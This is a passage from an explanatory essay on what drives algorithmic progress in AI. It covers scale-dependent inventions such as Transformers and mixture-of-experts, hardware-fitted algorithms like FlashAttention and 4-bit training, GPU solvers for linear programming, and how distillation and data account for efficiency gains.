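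The zero is less certain than the 63% because it assumes a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, which Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies and didn't test. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the gain increases with compute. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. They then trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens.

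By their fitted formula, the advantage of such a design rises by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. With compute growing about fourfold a year, the figure of zero would rise to roughly 15%. That is still far below 63%, so the choice of baseline matters a lot. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that this change makes the share of progress that depends on scale larger than 88%. It also cites another study that estimated a 20-fold gain from mixture-of-experts at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies agree that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely.

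### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest runs in the LSTM comparison used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1/100,000 of the 2023 budget. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho called an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. He also pointed out that the difference in slopes might change with scale, in which case small experiments couldn't show what happens at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. If the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes make up most of the gain throughout that range. The estimate of 3,360-fold is therefore very uncertain, but the conclusion that a few changes account for most of the explained gain is more reliable.

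The LSTM's slope is the weakest part of the extrapolation. Developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but there is little research on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each family but took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study. One of the few they changed was dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Turning it off lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on the LSTM's own curve, getting the same improvement by scaling up would take about eight times as much compute, a factor as large as the whole gap between LSTMs and Transformers at small scale. Better settings for larger LSTMs could make their curve steeper and the extrapolated gap much smaller.

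But other evidence supports a large gap. An earlier study of speech models also found a steeper slope for Transformers. At 2017 budgets, the extrapolation gives a gain of about 77-fold, close to the roughly 60-fold that the 2024 study behind the 22,000-fold figure attributed to the Transformer using a completely different method. But several studies found that other design changes hardly affect the slope, so the Transformer may be unusual.

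None of the experiments tested better data. Gundlach and colleagues judged that most web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three, though one study claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset. If Ho is right that data explains much of recent progress, the experiments missed an important source of it. The benefit of a data improvement can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helped models trained with little compute but became harmful as compute increased.

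The experiments also left out post-training, which may depend strongly on scale. When developers train a model by rewarding correct answers, it has to get some answers right before there is anything to reward, and a model that is too small almost never does. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably works better at larger scale, but admits that no one has measured its compute-equivalent gain across scales.

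### Sorting inventions by how much compute they need

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had earlier suspected the same pattern. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, they divided inventions into *compute-independent* ones, which help about equally at every scale, and *compute-dependent* ones, which help a great deal at large scale but do little or even cause harm at small scale. Mostly from published results, they estimated that two inventions they classed as compute-dependent, the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, gave gains of 20- to 50-fold and 7- to 11-fold respectively. The compute-independent inventions they studied gave gains of 1.7-fold or less.

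Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, summarized it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and suggested that compute-dependent inventions account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain. That share depends on how one divides up gains that multiply. On a logarithmic scale, the study's estimates give 86 to 89%.

The researchers also tested some of the inventions on two small language models. A value below 1 in the table means the invention wasted compute.

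| Invention | Predicted type | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two inventions reduce the work a Transformer does when it looks back at earlier words. They did less harm in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted, but they never became useful. The supposedly compute-independent inventions fit the theory less well, because their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are probably too few to show a trend, however. If the decline continued, these inventions would soon provide no gain, which is hard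 to believe because nearly all large models use them in some form. The researchers also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although the larger model needs about 600,000 to finish training, so they may have compared the two models at different stages of learning.

The experiments therefore only weakly support the classification. Which group an invention belongs to also matters less than how quickly its gain changes with compute, which Gundlach and colleagues designed their scaling runs to measure.

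Josephson concludes that the largest advances need a lot of compute to develop and test, as well as to use. The Transformer is a poor example of this, because its inventors' own comparisons already showed at least a 20-fold saving in compute with a model that took only about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. An invention can become more valuable with scale and still take little compute to discover, provided that it shows some advantage in small tests. Kaplan's rule is a better example, since the two rules were nearly equivalent at the scale of a small experiment.

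Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many advantages that an outsider would miss. Both points fit the evidence from optimizers, where medium-sized tests corrected the results of small ones.

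Growth in compute also makes a scale-dependent method easier to recognize. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. A researcher in 2012 would have needed a much more careful experiment to notice the Transformer's advantage.

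## Algorithms are chosen and designed to fit the available chips

Compute figures count every floating-point operation alike, but a chip can perform some operations hundreds of times faster than others. Two algorithms that need the same number of FLOP can therefore take very different amounts of time, and a new kind of chip can change which one is faster. This is a third way hardware progress can produce software progress, separate from Hanson's two explanations.

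### What makes an algorithm fast on a chip

A central processing unit (CPU), the main processor of an ordinary computer, has a few powerful cores that are good at long chains of dependent steps. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) compares the peak performance of an Intel CPU running 16 threads and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The GPU can do about 100 times as much arithmetic per second but read only about 15 times as much data per second from its memory.

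An algorithm gets the full benefit of the GPU only if it does a lot of arithmetic on each number it reads. By those figures, the H100 has to perform about 100 operations per number to stay busy, and the CPU about 15. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about 1,000 operations per input number, enough to keep either chip busy. Multiplying one such matrix by a single column of numbers takes only two operations per matrix entry, so the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data.

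Recent AI chips are even more specialized, with circuits called tensor cores that only multiply small matrices. According to *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), each of the 148 processing blocks on NVIDIA's B200 can do 8,192 matrix-multiplication operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. A chip can also move and multiply more numbers per second if each has fewer digits, provided it has circuits for the shorter format.

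Large models also depend on the links between chips. These links are slower than a chip's own memory, and those between servers are the slowest. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token to experts on at most four servers. Its developers added this limit to reduce traffic over the slow links, and it would be of little use if the model ran on a single enormous chip.

### Neural networks before and after GPUs

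In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks, which have many layers. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989. They had invented backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, in 1963 and had since reinvented it twice. They had also just combined it with the type of network later used for images. But deep networks were not widely accepted until decades later.

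Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs. Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, and CPUs did these almost one step at a time, so most of the effort went into moving numbers to and from memory. In the early 1980s some researchers were already arguing that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. Engineers built parallel machines, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but designed most of them for the logic programs that dominated AI at the time. A few later chips were meant for neural networks, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them.

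Video games created a market for GPUs, which companies developed for graphics. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs were also good at training neural networks. In 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

That example also shows that GPUs weren't strictly necessary, since Google used CPUs. GPUs made such experiments affordable for almost everyone else, which fits Hanson's idea that cheap computation lets people try more things. Researchers had also lacked other things, including large collections of labeled images.

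A stricter test of Hooker's argument would be an idea that was better than its rivals but failed because it didn't suit the chips. She acknowledges that such cases are hard to establish, because nobody knows how an idea would have done on different hardware. One candidate is the capsule network, an image-recognition design intended to handle rotated objects better. Barham and Isard reported in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. This slowed researchers who wanted to try it, although it might have failed even on chips that suited it.

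Chipmakers have good reasons to design for algorithms already in use. According to Hooker, a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and made economic sense only if it stayed in use for more than three years. Matrix multiplication was a safe choice to design for because existing models depended on it. Chips designed for it then gave researchers another reason to use it in new models.

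### Why a Transformer uses a GPU better than a recurrent network does

At each token, a recurrent network such as the LSTM updates its running summary of the text. In simplified form:

new summary = f(W × old summary + U × new token)

W and U are matrices of parameters, and f is a simple function. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 updates, and each must wait for the previous one to finish. Each update multiplies W by a single column of numbers, which leaves a GPU waiting for data. Developers can process many texts together so that the chip uses each entry of W several times, but this doesn't shorten the chain of updates.

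A Transformer layer handles all the tokens in a training text together:

1. It multiplies the whole text by three parameter matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. Stacked up, these form the matrices Q, K and V.
2. It multiplies Q by K to get a score for every pair of tokens, which measures how relevant one is to the other.
3. It hides the scores for later tokens, so that the model can't see the words it has to predict, and converts each remaining row of scores into weights that add up to one. This conversion, called softmax, uses exponentials.
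4. It multiplies the weights by V, which gives each token a weighted average of the values of earlier tokens and its own.

Most of the Transformer's work is large matrix multiplication, and it can process the tokens in a text in parallel. The number of steps that must happen in order grows with the number of layers, typically dozens, instead of with the thousands of tokens in the text. However, the Transformer does more arithmetic on long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of attention scores.

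The advantage applies to training and to processing a prompt. When a Transformer generates an answer, it produces one token at a time, much as a recurrent network does.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM in FLOP, a count of operations that doesn't depend on how fast a chip performs them. If the Transformer also uses more of the chip's capacity, its advantage in time and money is larger than the one they found. Recurrent layers have partly returned in a form that suits GPUs. The designers of Mamba-2, a newer recurrent layer, arranged its calculations so that training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and NVIDIA combines such layers with attention in its Nemotron-H models.

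### FlashAttention

The matrix of scores is too big for a chip's fastest memory. For a text of 32,768 tokens, it has about a billion entries, which take about two gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Each layer of a model has many such matrices. The fast shared memory in each processing block of a B200 holds only 232 kilobytes, according to *FLAMIA* (2026). A straightforward program therefore writes the scores to the GPU's slower main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, writes the weights to main memory, and reads them back to multiply them by V.

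FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids storing the full matrix. It calculates a small tile of scores in fast memory, uses it at once and discards it. The difficulty is that every weight depends on all the scores in its row. If a token's scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the matching values are v₁, v₂ and so on, its output is:

(e^s₁ × v₁ + e^s₂ × v₂ + …) / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

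The program can add up the numerator and denominator one tile at a time and divide at the end. To prevent the exponentials from becoming too large, it subtracts the largest score so far from every score. If a later tile contains a larger score, it multiplies both running totals by e^(old maximum − new maximum). The output is the same as before, apart from rounding.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that FlashAttention made attention two to three times as fast as a standard implementation, with smaller gains on older hardware. FlashAttention doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so an estimate of software efficiency based on FLOP would miss the improvement, while one based on chip-hours or dollars would include it.

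The method has had to be redesigned repeatedly. FlashAttention-3 was designed for the H100, and its 8-bit version gives no speedup on older GPUs. The B200 doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of exponentials or of reading from shared memory. By Zadouri and colleagues' formulas, matrix multiplication for a typical tile takes twice as long as the exponentials on an H100, but the two take the same time on a B200. FlashAttention-3 also couldn't run unchanged on the B200, which doesn't support the H100's instructions for matrix multiplication.

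FlashAttention-4 therefore approximates some of the exponentials with a polynomial, using units meant for ordinary multiplication and addition. It also skips rescaling the running totals when that isn't needed. On a B200 it was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own library and reached 71% of the chip's theoretical peak. The next version of the chip, the B300, computes exponentials twice as fast, so the polynomial approximation may soon matter less. Even chips of the same generation can need different programs. *MpFA* (2026) explains that attention programs written for NVIDIA's consumer Blackwell chips can't make full use of the data-center ones.

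### Training with four-bit numbers

Developers once trained neural networks mostly with 32-bit numbers, then moved to 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers, which have only eight possible magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format stores a shared scale for every 16 numbers to make this low precision usable. If the largest number in a group is 0.012, for example, a scale of 0.002 lets the chip store it as 6. Another number in the group, 0.0071, would be 3.55 on that scale, so the chip rounds it to 4 and treats it as 0.008.

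*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that, despite errors of that size, a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, almost matched an 8-bit version. The gap in loss widened slightly near the end of training, and the 4-bit model was a little worse at coding. Switching to a more precise format for the last part of training narrowed the gap in loss.

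*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a more recent model trained in NVFP4 for about the first three quarters of a planned 6 trillion tokens and in a 16-bit format for the rest. The 4-bit stage ran about 20% faster than 16-bit training would have. This is far less than the difference between the chip's peak 4-bit and 16-bit speeds, presumably because only some of the matrix multiplications used 4-bit numbers. The developers kept the stored parameters and the running totals in more precise formats.

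The speedup from 4-bit training requires both a chip with 4-bit circuits and a training method that tolerates the rounding errors, so it makes little sense to credit the gain to hardware or software alone. If a hardware estimate already includes the chip's 4-bit speed, counting the method as software progress double-counts some of the gain.

### Did serial algorithms slow down?

Hanson predicted on Overcoming Bias that serial algorithms, which run one step at a time, would improve more slowly, as serial chips had, while parallel algorithms would keep improving as fast as before.

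Linear programming is a good test because its two traditional methods are largely serial. The allowed solutions to a linear program form a many-sided shape, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. Each move depends on the last. Gurobi's *Using GPUs to Solve LPs vs MIPs* explains that this makes the method hard to parallelize on CPUs and even harder on GPUs. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the shape and solve a large system of equations at each step. GPUs can speed up part of that work, but much of the rest is sequential.

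Algorithmic gains in linear programming slowed sharply after 2001, which fits the serial half of the prediction well. A 2017 talk from Gurobi called for more research on linear-programming algorithms because "there has been little progress since 2004". Mixed-integer programming is a counterexample. Koch and colleagues found that its algorithms gained more than hardware did over the same two decades, though partly by using more processor cores.

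The parallel half depends on a different kind of algorithm, the *first-order method*. Suppose the aim is to minimize a cost c·x, where x is a list of amounts that can't be negative and must satisfy the equations Ax = b. The method also keeps a list of prices, y, one for each equation, and repeats two updates:

new x = x + η(Aᵀy − c), with negative amounts set to zero

new y = y + σ(b − A(2 × new x − x))

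Here Aᵀ is the matrix A with its rows and columns swapped, and η and σ are step sizes. Each round uses the prices to adjust the amounts toward satisfying the equations, and uses the amounts to correct the prices. This requires little more than two multiplications of a matrix by a column of numbers, which a GPU can spread over thousands of cores.

This multiplication also needs much less memory. For a typical 5-megabyte test problem, Lu and Yang found that it needs about 1 megabyte of additional memory, whereas the main calculation in an interior-point method needs 481 megabytes.

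First-order methods for linear programming date back to the 1950s. The solver PDLP builds on one that came from image processing. In its basic form, that method solved only 113 of 383 test problems to moderate accuracy within 100,000 iterations. By 2021, PDLP's developers had raised that to 371, still on CPUs. A GPU version followed in November 2023, and within a year the developers of several leading solvers had added the method or announced plans to.

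Moving to a GPU made the method about 11 times as fast on medium-sized problems and 18 times as fast on large ones. These speedups are close to the GPU's 15-fold advantage in reading memory and far below its 100-fold advantage in arithmetic, as expected for an algorithm that does little arithmetic on each number it reads.

Lu and Yang also compared an improved GPU version with Gurobi's interior-point method on a CPU. Presolve simplifies the problem first, for instance by removing redundant constraints.

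| Accuracy required | Presolve | Interior-point on a CPU (average seconds) | First-order on a GPU (average seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 10,000 | No | 14.9 | 8.6 |
| 1 part in 10,000 | Yes | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 part in 100 million | No | 16.5 | 24.8 |
| 1 part in 100 million | Yes | 5.0 | 18.1 |

The GPU does better only in the first row, and it is a much more expensive chip. Lu and Yang point out that Gurobi designed its presolve for the older methods, so it may not help the older and newer methods equally.

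Newer results are a little better for GPUs. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a set of slides updated in March 2026, compares many solvers on 65 problems. The best CPU solver took 25.3 seconds on average and solved all of them. The best GPU solver took 21.2 seconds on an H100 and 15.1 on a B200, and solved 64. Mittelmann also ran four GPU solvers on twelve much larger problems, with 6 million to 250 million variables. Together they solved eleven, but no single solver solved more than eight.

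The older methods are still clearly better when users need precise answers. *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods* (Rothberg, 2026) found that Gurobi's interior-point method took 16% longer than a low-accuracy first-order run on a GPU, but its largest constraint violation was typically 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.05 for the first-order run. Tightening the first-order method's accuracy made it take 3.6 times as long, and its errors were still about 1,000 times larger than the interior-point method's. Rothberg works for Gurobi, which sells both kinds of solver. Simplex also remains better for small problems. On 29 small problems with no valid solution, Gurobi's simplex method detected this in about a hundredth of a second, while a leading GPU solver took about a second or more.

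But on a few large problems, GPU solvers are much faster. In one well-known case, an interior-point method took 16 hours on a CPU, while a GPU solver took less than 15 minutes.

The GPU algorithms are also improving quickly. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) report in an updated version of *cuPDLPx* that their current solver is 7 to 11.5 times as fast as the GPU solver of November 2023, with both running on an H100. Part of the gain came from adding presolve. Judging by the release that introduced it, the other changes made the solver about four to seven times as fast in three years, a gain of 60 to 90% a year. Linear programming as a whole improved much more slowly between 2001 and 2020, at 12% a year.

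Linear programming therefore fits Hanson's prediction fairly well, but hardware may not be the whole reason. Lu and Yang liken first-order methods today to interior-point methods in the 1990s, when those were new and also improving fast. Hanson's hypothesis also doesn't easily explain the long delay. Researchers were training neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s, but it took until 2023, well over a decade later, for someone to have an algorithm good enough for a competitive general-purpose linear-programming solver on GPUs.

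### If chips stopped changing

Each new chip design makes some existing programs inefficient, so programmers have to adapt them. If designs stopped changing, this work would eventually run out, because no program can exceed a chip's peak speed. FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of the B200 chip's peak speed in the best case, so tuning the same calculation could make it at most 1.4 times as fast on that chip. This limit doesn't apply to algorithms that need less arithmetic.

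This kind of adaptation is probably a small part of software progress in AI training. At a rate of threefold a year, software efficiency rises ninefold in the roughly two years between chip generations. The 20% gain from 4-bit training and the 1.3-fold gain in attention, which is only part of a model's computation, are small by comparison. The Transformer's suitability for GPUs probably mattered much more, but researchers can switch to it only once.

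A fixed chip would also give programmers time to learn how to use it fully. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% on the same B200 about six months after FlashAttention-4 appeared, although one of the four kinds of calculation they tested became slightly slower. According to *AVO* (2026), which uses AI agents to search for better programs, improving on FlashAttention-4 requires deep knowledge of the hardware, broad exploration and repeated debugging. People may not bother with such work if a new chip will soon make it obsolete. Hooker describes a similar problem in earlier decades, when general-purpose processors improved so fast that specialized machines were rarely worth building.

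How much software could improve on a fixed chip depends on how well people have already adapted it to that chip. Further tuning of attention on a B200 would probably gain little. Linear programming had far more room to improve, as its large gains on the H100 show, and the same may be true of other fields whose main algorithms are still designed for CPUs. But ideas like the capsule network need operations that GPUs perform slowly, so they would stay at a disadvantage unless someone found a way to express them as matrix multiplication.

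## Part of software progress is computing power spent earlier

A trained model can reduce the compute needed for later work long after its own training has ended. Developers can use its answers to train a smaller model, have it write or sort training text, or build it into a conventional program. Estimates of software efficiency usually count only the compute used in the later work, so they attribute the whole reduction to software progress, although part of it came from the earlier computation. Neither of Hanson's explanations covers this link between hardware and software.

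### What DistilBERT cost

In *distillation*, a small model, the student, learns to imitate a large one, the teacher. Ordinary training shows a language model a text with a word missing and adjusts the model toward the word the writer used. A teacher provides more information, because the student can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to many different words. For the gap at the end of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", for example, Google's language model BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to many other sensible words.

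In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), Sanh, Debut and colleagues used this method to make a student with half the layers of its teacher, BERT. The student scored 77.0 on a collection of nine language tests, 97% of BERT's 79.5. According to an earlier article Ho co-wrote, which he quotes in his essay for Epoch AI, training the student took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, which would be a saving of more than thirtyfold.

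The 3% seems to come from comparing DistilBERT with RoBERTa, which wasn't its teacher. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight V100 GPUs for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours. That is 3% of the GPU-hours used for RoBERTa, which they mention for scale and which took 1,024 V100s for a day. Google trained DistilBERT's teacher on 16 of its own chips for four days, according to *BERT* (2018). Those hours can't easily be converted into V100 hours, but *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) reports that NVIDIA could train a BERT model on 64 V100s in 79.2 hours, or about 5,070 GPU-hours. DistilBERT used 14% of that, a saving of about sevenfold. If NVIDIA's figure is for the larger version of BERT, which took Google four times as many chip-hours as the teacher, the saving was smaller.

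The gain also depends on how much of the teacher's training the estimate includes:

| What the estimate counts | Gain if the student took 3% | Gain if the student took 14% |
|---|---|---|
| The student only | 33-fold | 7-fold |
| The student and a tenth of the teacher | 7.7-fold | 4.1-fold |
| The student and the whole teacher | 0.97 | 0.88 |

A value below 1 means that distillation used more compute than training BERT alone. Counting a tenth of the teacher's training compute makes sense if ten projects share the teacher. So many people used BERT that each user's share of its training compute was tiny, and distillation did save them compute. But they could save it only because Google had already done the larger computation.

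Another problem with the 33-fold figure is that DistilBERT reached only 97% of BERT's score. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a small BERT in the ordinary way with a forty-fifth of the base version's compute, and it reached 91% of the base version's score. A straight line between the two versions' results, with compute on a logarithmic scale, suggests that ordinary training would reach 97% with about a quarter of the base version's compute. At equal performance, DistilBERT may have reduced compute only about twofold, even without counting the teacher's. This estimate is very rough because the two papers averaged the tests differently.

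ELECTRA achieved a similar saving without a teacher. BERT learns by guessing the 15% of words that its developers hide. Clark and colleagues instead replaced some words with plausible alternatives and trained their model to identify whether each word in the text was the original, so it learned from all the words. A small version reached 97% of BERT's score with a forty-fifth of the compute, including the compute for the small network that chose the replacements. Unlike DistilBERT, ELECTRA didn't need an earlier large training run, a difference that scores and training compute alone don't show.

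### Why distillation doesn't raise the frontier

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation is worth its full cost. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The total compute is roughly

3 × s × (student's tokens) + t × (student's tokens) + 3 × t × (teacher's tokens)

Here s and t are the FLOP that the student and the teacher use to process one token, and training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as processing it. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher on the student's text, and train the teacher. Estimates of software efficiency usually include only the student's training.

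When Busbridge and colleagues counted all the compute, including the teacher's, and the teacher had only one student, ordinary training always gave a better model than distillation for the same compute. If the teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation was more efficient up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students, but ordinary training always caught up eventually. A better teacher helped only up to a point, beyond which the student could no longer imitate it well and became worse.

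Distillation is thus mainly a way to reproduce existing capabilities with less computing power, rather than surpass them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes the same distinction. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation might produce a nearly equal model with 10²⁴ FLOP. But as Ho points out, it doesn't let a company use 10²⁵ FLOP to get something better than the best existing model, because there is no better model to learn from.

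There are partial exceptions. Some of Busbridge and colleagues' student models did better than their teachers. A company can also keep its largest model private and release a student distilled from it, which improves the best public model. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Even then, the company would have had to train the larger model first.

For recent models, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation can cut compute severalfold if the student has to keep a broad range of abilities, and by much more if it needs only a few. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family, with these results on a mathematics test and a test of difficult science questions:

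| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student retained most of the teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA's science questions it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. An efficiency estimate based on MATH alone would therefore make distillation look far more effective than one based on GPQA.

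A severalfold saving is also small compared with measured rates of software progress. If software efficiency triples every year, a fivefold saving equals about a year and a half of progress. Distillation can keep contributing only if teacher models keep improving, and better teacher models have usually needed more compute.

### Text and chess positions that a computer has already worked through

Developers can also transfer what a large model has learned by training another model on text that the large model generates, such as exercises, explanations and worked solutions. Producing this *synthetic data* can take a lot of compute. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter of the generating model, and training on a token takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter of the model being trained. If the generating model is ten times as large as the model being trained, generating the text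 takes more than three times as much compute as training on it once. Developers can spread that compute over several models by training them on the same text.

Using a model to filter existing text takes much less computing power. Suppose a model 1% the size of the one developers want to train reads ten tokens for every one it keeps. By the same arithmetic, the filtering adds about 3% to the computing power needed for training.

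Chess programs store earlier computation in a different form. Older versions of Stockfish judged positions by rules that people had written. Since 2020 the program has used a small neural network, which its developers first trained on millions of positions that slower, deeper searches had already scored. The network evaluates a position quickly and gives the program some of the benefit of those searches. The 32-fold software gain between the 2013 and 2021 versions doesn't count the computation used to produce the network. But the roughly 50-fold gain over the 1995 champion was measured with Stockfish 8, which had no neural network. Chess software had therefore improved a great deal before anyone added this kind of stored computation, although Stockfish's developers had also used computation to choose their changes, by running many test games.

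### The case that most of the progress is in the data

If synthetic and filtered data account for most software progress, computing power spent earlier could matter a lot. Millidge (2025) argues from experience in the field that data is the main driver, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are close to what the benchmarks test. Nobody measures how much each model recalls of obscure forum posts from 2008, where Millidge suggests Llama 2 is probably better.

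Companies also buy data directly. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as Millidge could tell. The money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and show their reasoning. It also pays for practice environments, such as close copies of the Airbnb or Amazon websites, where a model can learn to complete tasks.

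Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and suggested getting some by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a much larger crawl of the web. Patel and Han then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

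Better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. If the two were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the combined improvement was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Data's share of the combined gain therefore depends on which is counted first, though data contributed more than designs in either order. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 92% of the gain if it is counted first. If designs are counted first, better data adds only about fourfold, or 52%.

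The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests use ordinary English prose and training on that other material helps little with them. Patel and Han also warn that small models benefit more from careful filtering than large ones, which can tolerate poor text and need more text to train on. Many design improvements, however, keep very large training runs stable, so an experiment with small models would miss much of their value.

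### Reasons for doubt

A 15-fold gain in software efficiency over six years is far less than the 729-fold gain implied by the usual estimates of threefold a year. Synthetic data and text by paid experts, which Patel and Han did not test, might explain part of the difference. So might improvements that appear only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains they could explain to two such improvements, but they measured progress by how well models predict text. The benefits of data aimed at particular tasks would probably show up more clearly in test scores.

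There is also evidence that stored compute doesn't explain most software progress. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because a teacher's compute doesn't appear in the student's training budget. They still found a central rate of sixfold a year, though with a very wide range. If distillation were responsible for most software progress, excluding those models should have produced a much slower rate. Ho gives this as one reason he isn't fully convinced that data explains the numbers. However, researchers can exclude only the models they know to be distilled, and companies rarely say how much of their training text came from other models.

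The exclusion does not remove gains from better filtering or human work, so data could still be the main source of progress while stored compute is a minor one.

### Which data gains depend on hardware

The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured came mostly from collecting more web pages, extracting their text better and filtering it. None of this needs a huge earlier training run. UltraFineWeb, for example, used a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model. Testing such filters takes some computing power, but the tests can use small models, so this part of data progress depends only weakly on hardware.

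Producing expert-written questions and practice environments mainly requires paying people for their time, so a company could keep buying them if its stock of chips stopped growing. But they may be worth little without a capable model. Millidge attributes the recent success of training by trial and error partly to starting models that had become good enough to succeed some of the time. Years of growing training compute helped produce those models.

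Synthetic data is most closely tied to hardware, since its quality depends on the model that generates it and its quantity depends on the compute available to generate it. It may also become more important. Patel and Han note that most of the collections they studied were selected from the same web crawl, and that developers can improve a fixed body of text only so far. Once filtering stops helping, better data will have to come from people or models. Software progress will depend more on compute as more of that data comes from models.

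## Better software also improves chips

Software progress can also lead to hardware progress. Engineers use programs at nearly every step of designing and making a chip, and AI systems have started to do some of the engineers' work. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson dismissed the idea that algorithms drive hardware progress. If he was wrong, each kind of progress contributes to the other, and the two might accelerate together even if neither could alone.

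### Where software enters chipmaking

A chip starts as a description of what its circuits should do, written much like a computer program. A synthesis program turns this description into a list of logic gates and their connections. Verification programs check that the circuit behaves as intended, because fixing a mistake after manufacture can take months. Other programs place the parts, route the wires between them and check that signals arrive on time. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called *tape-out*.

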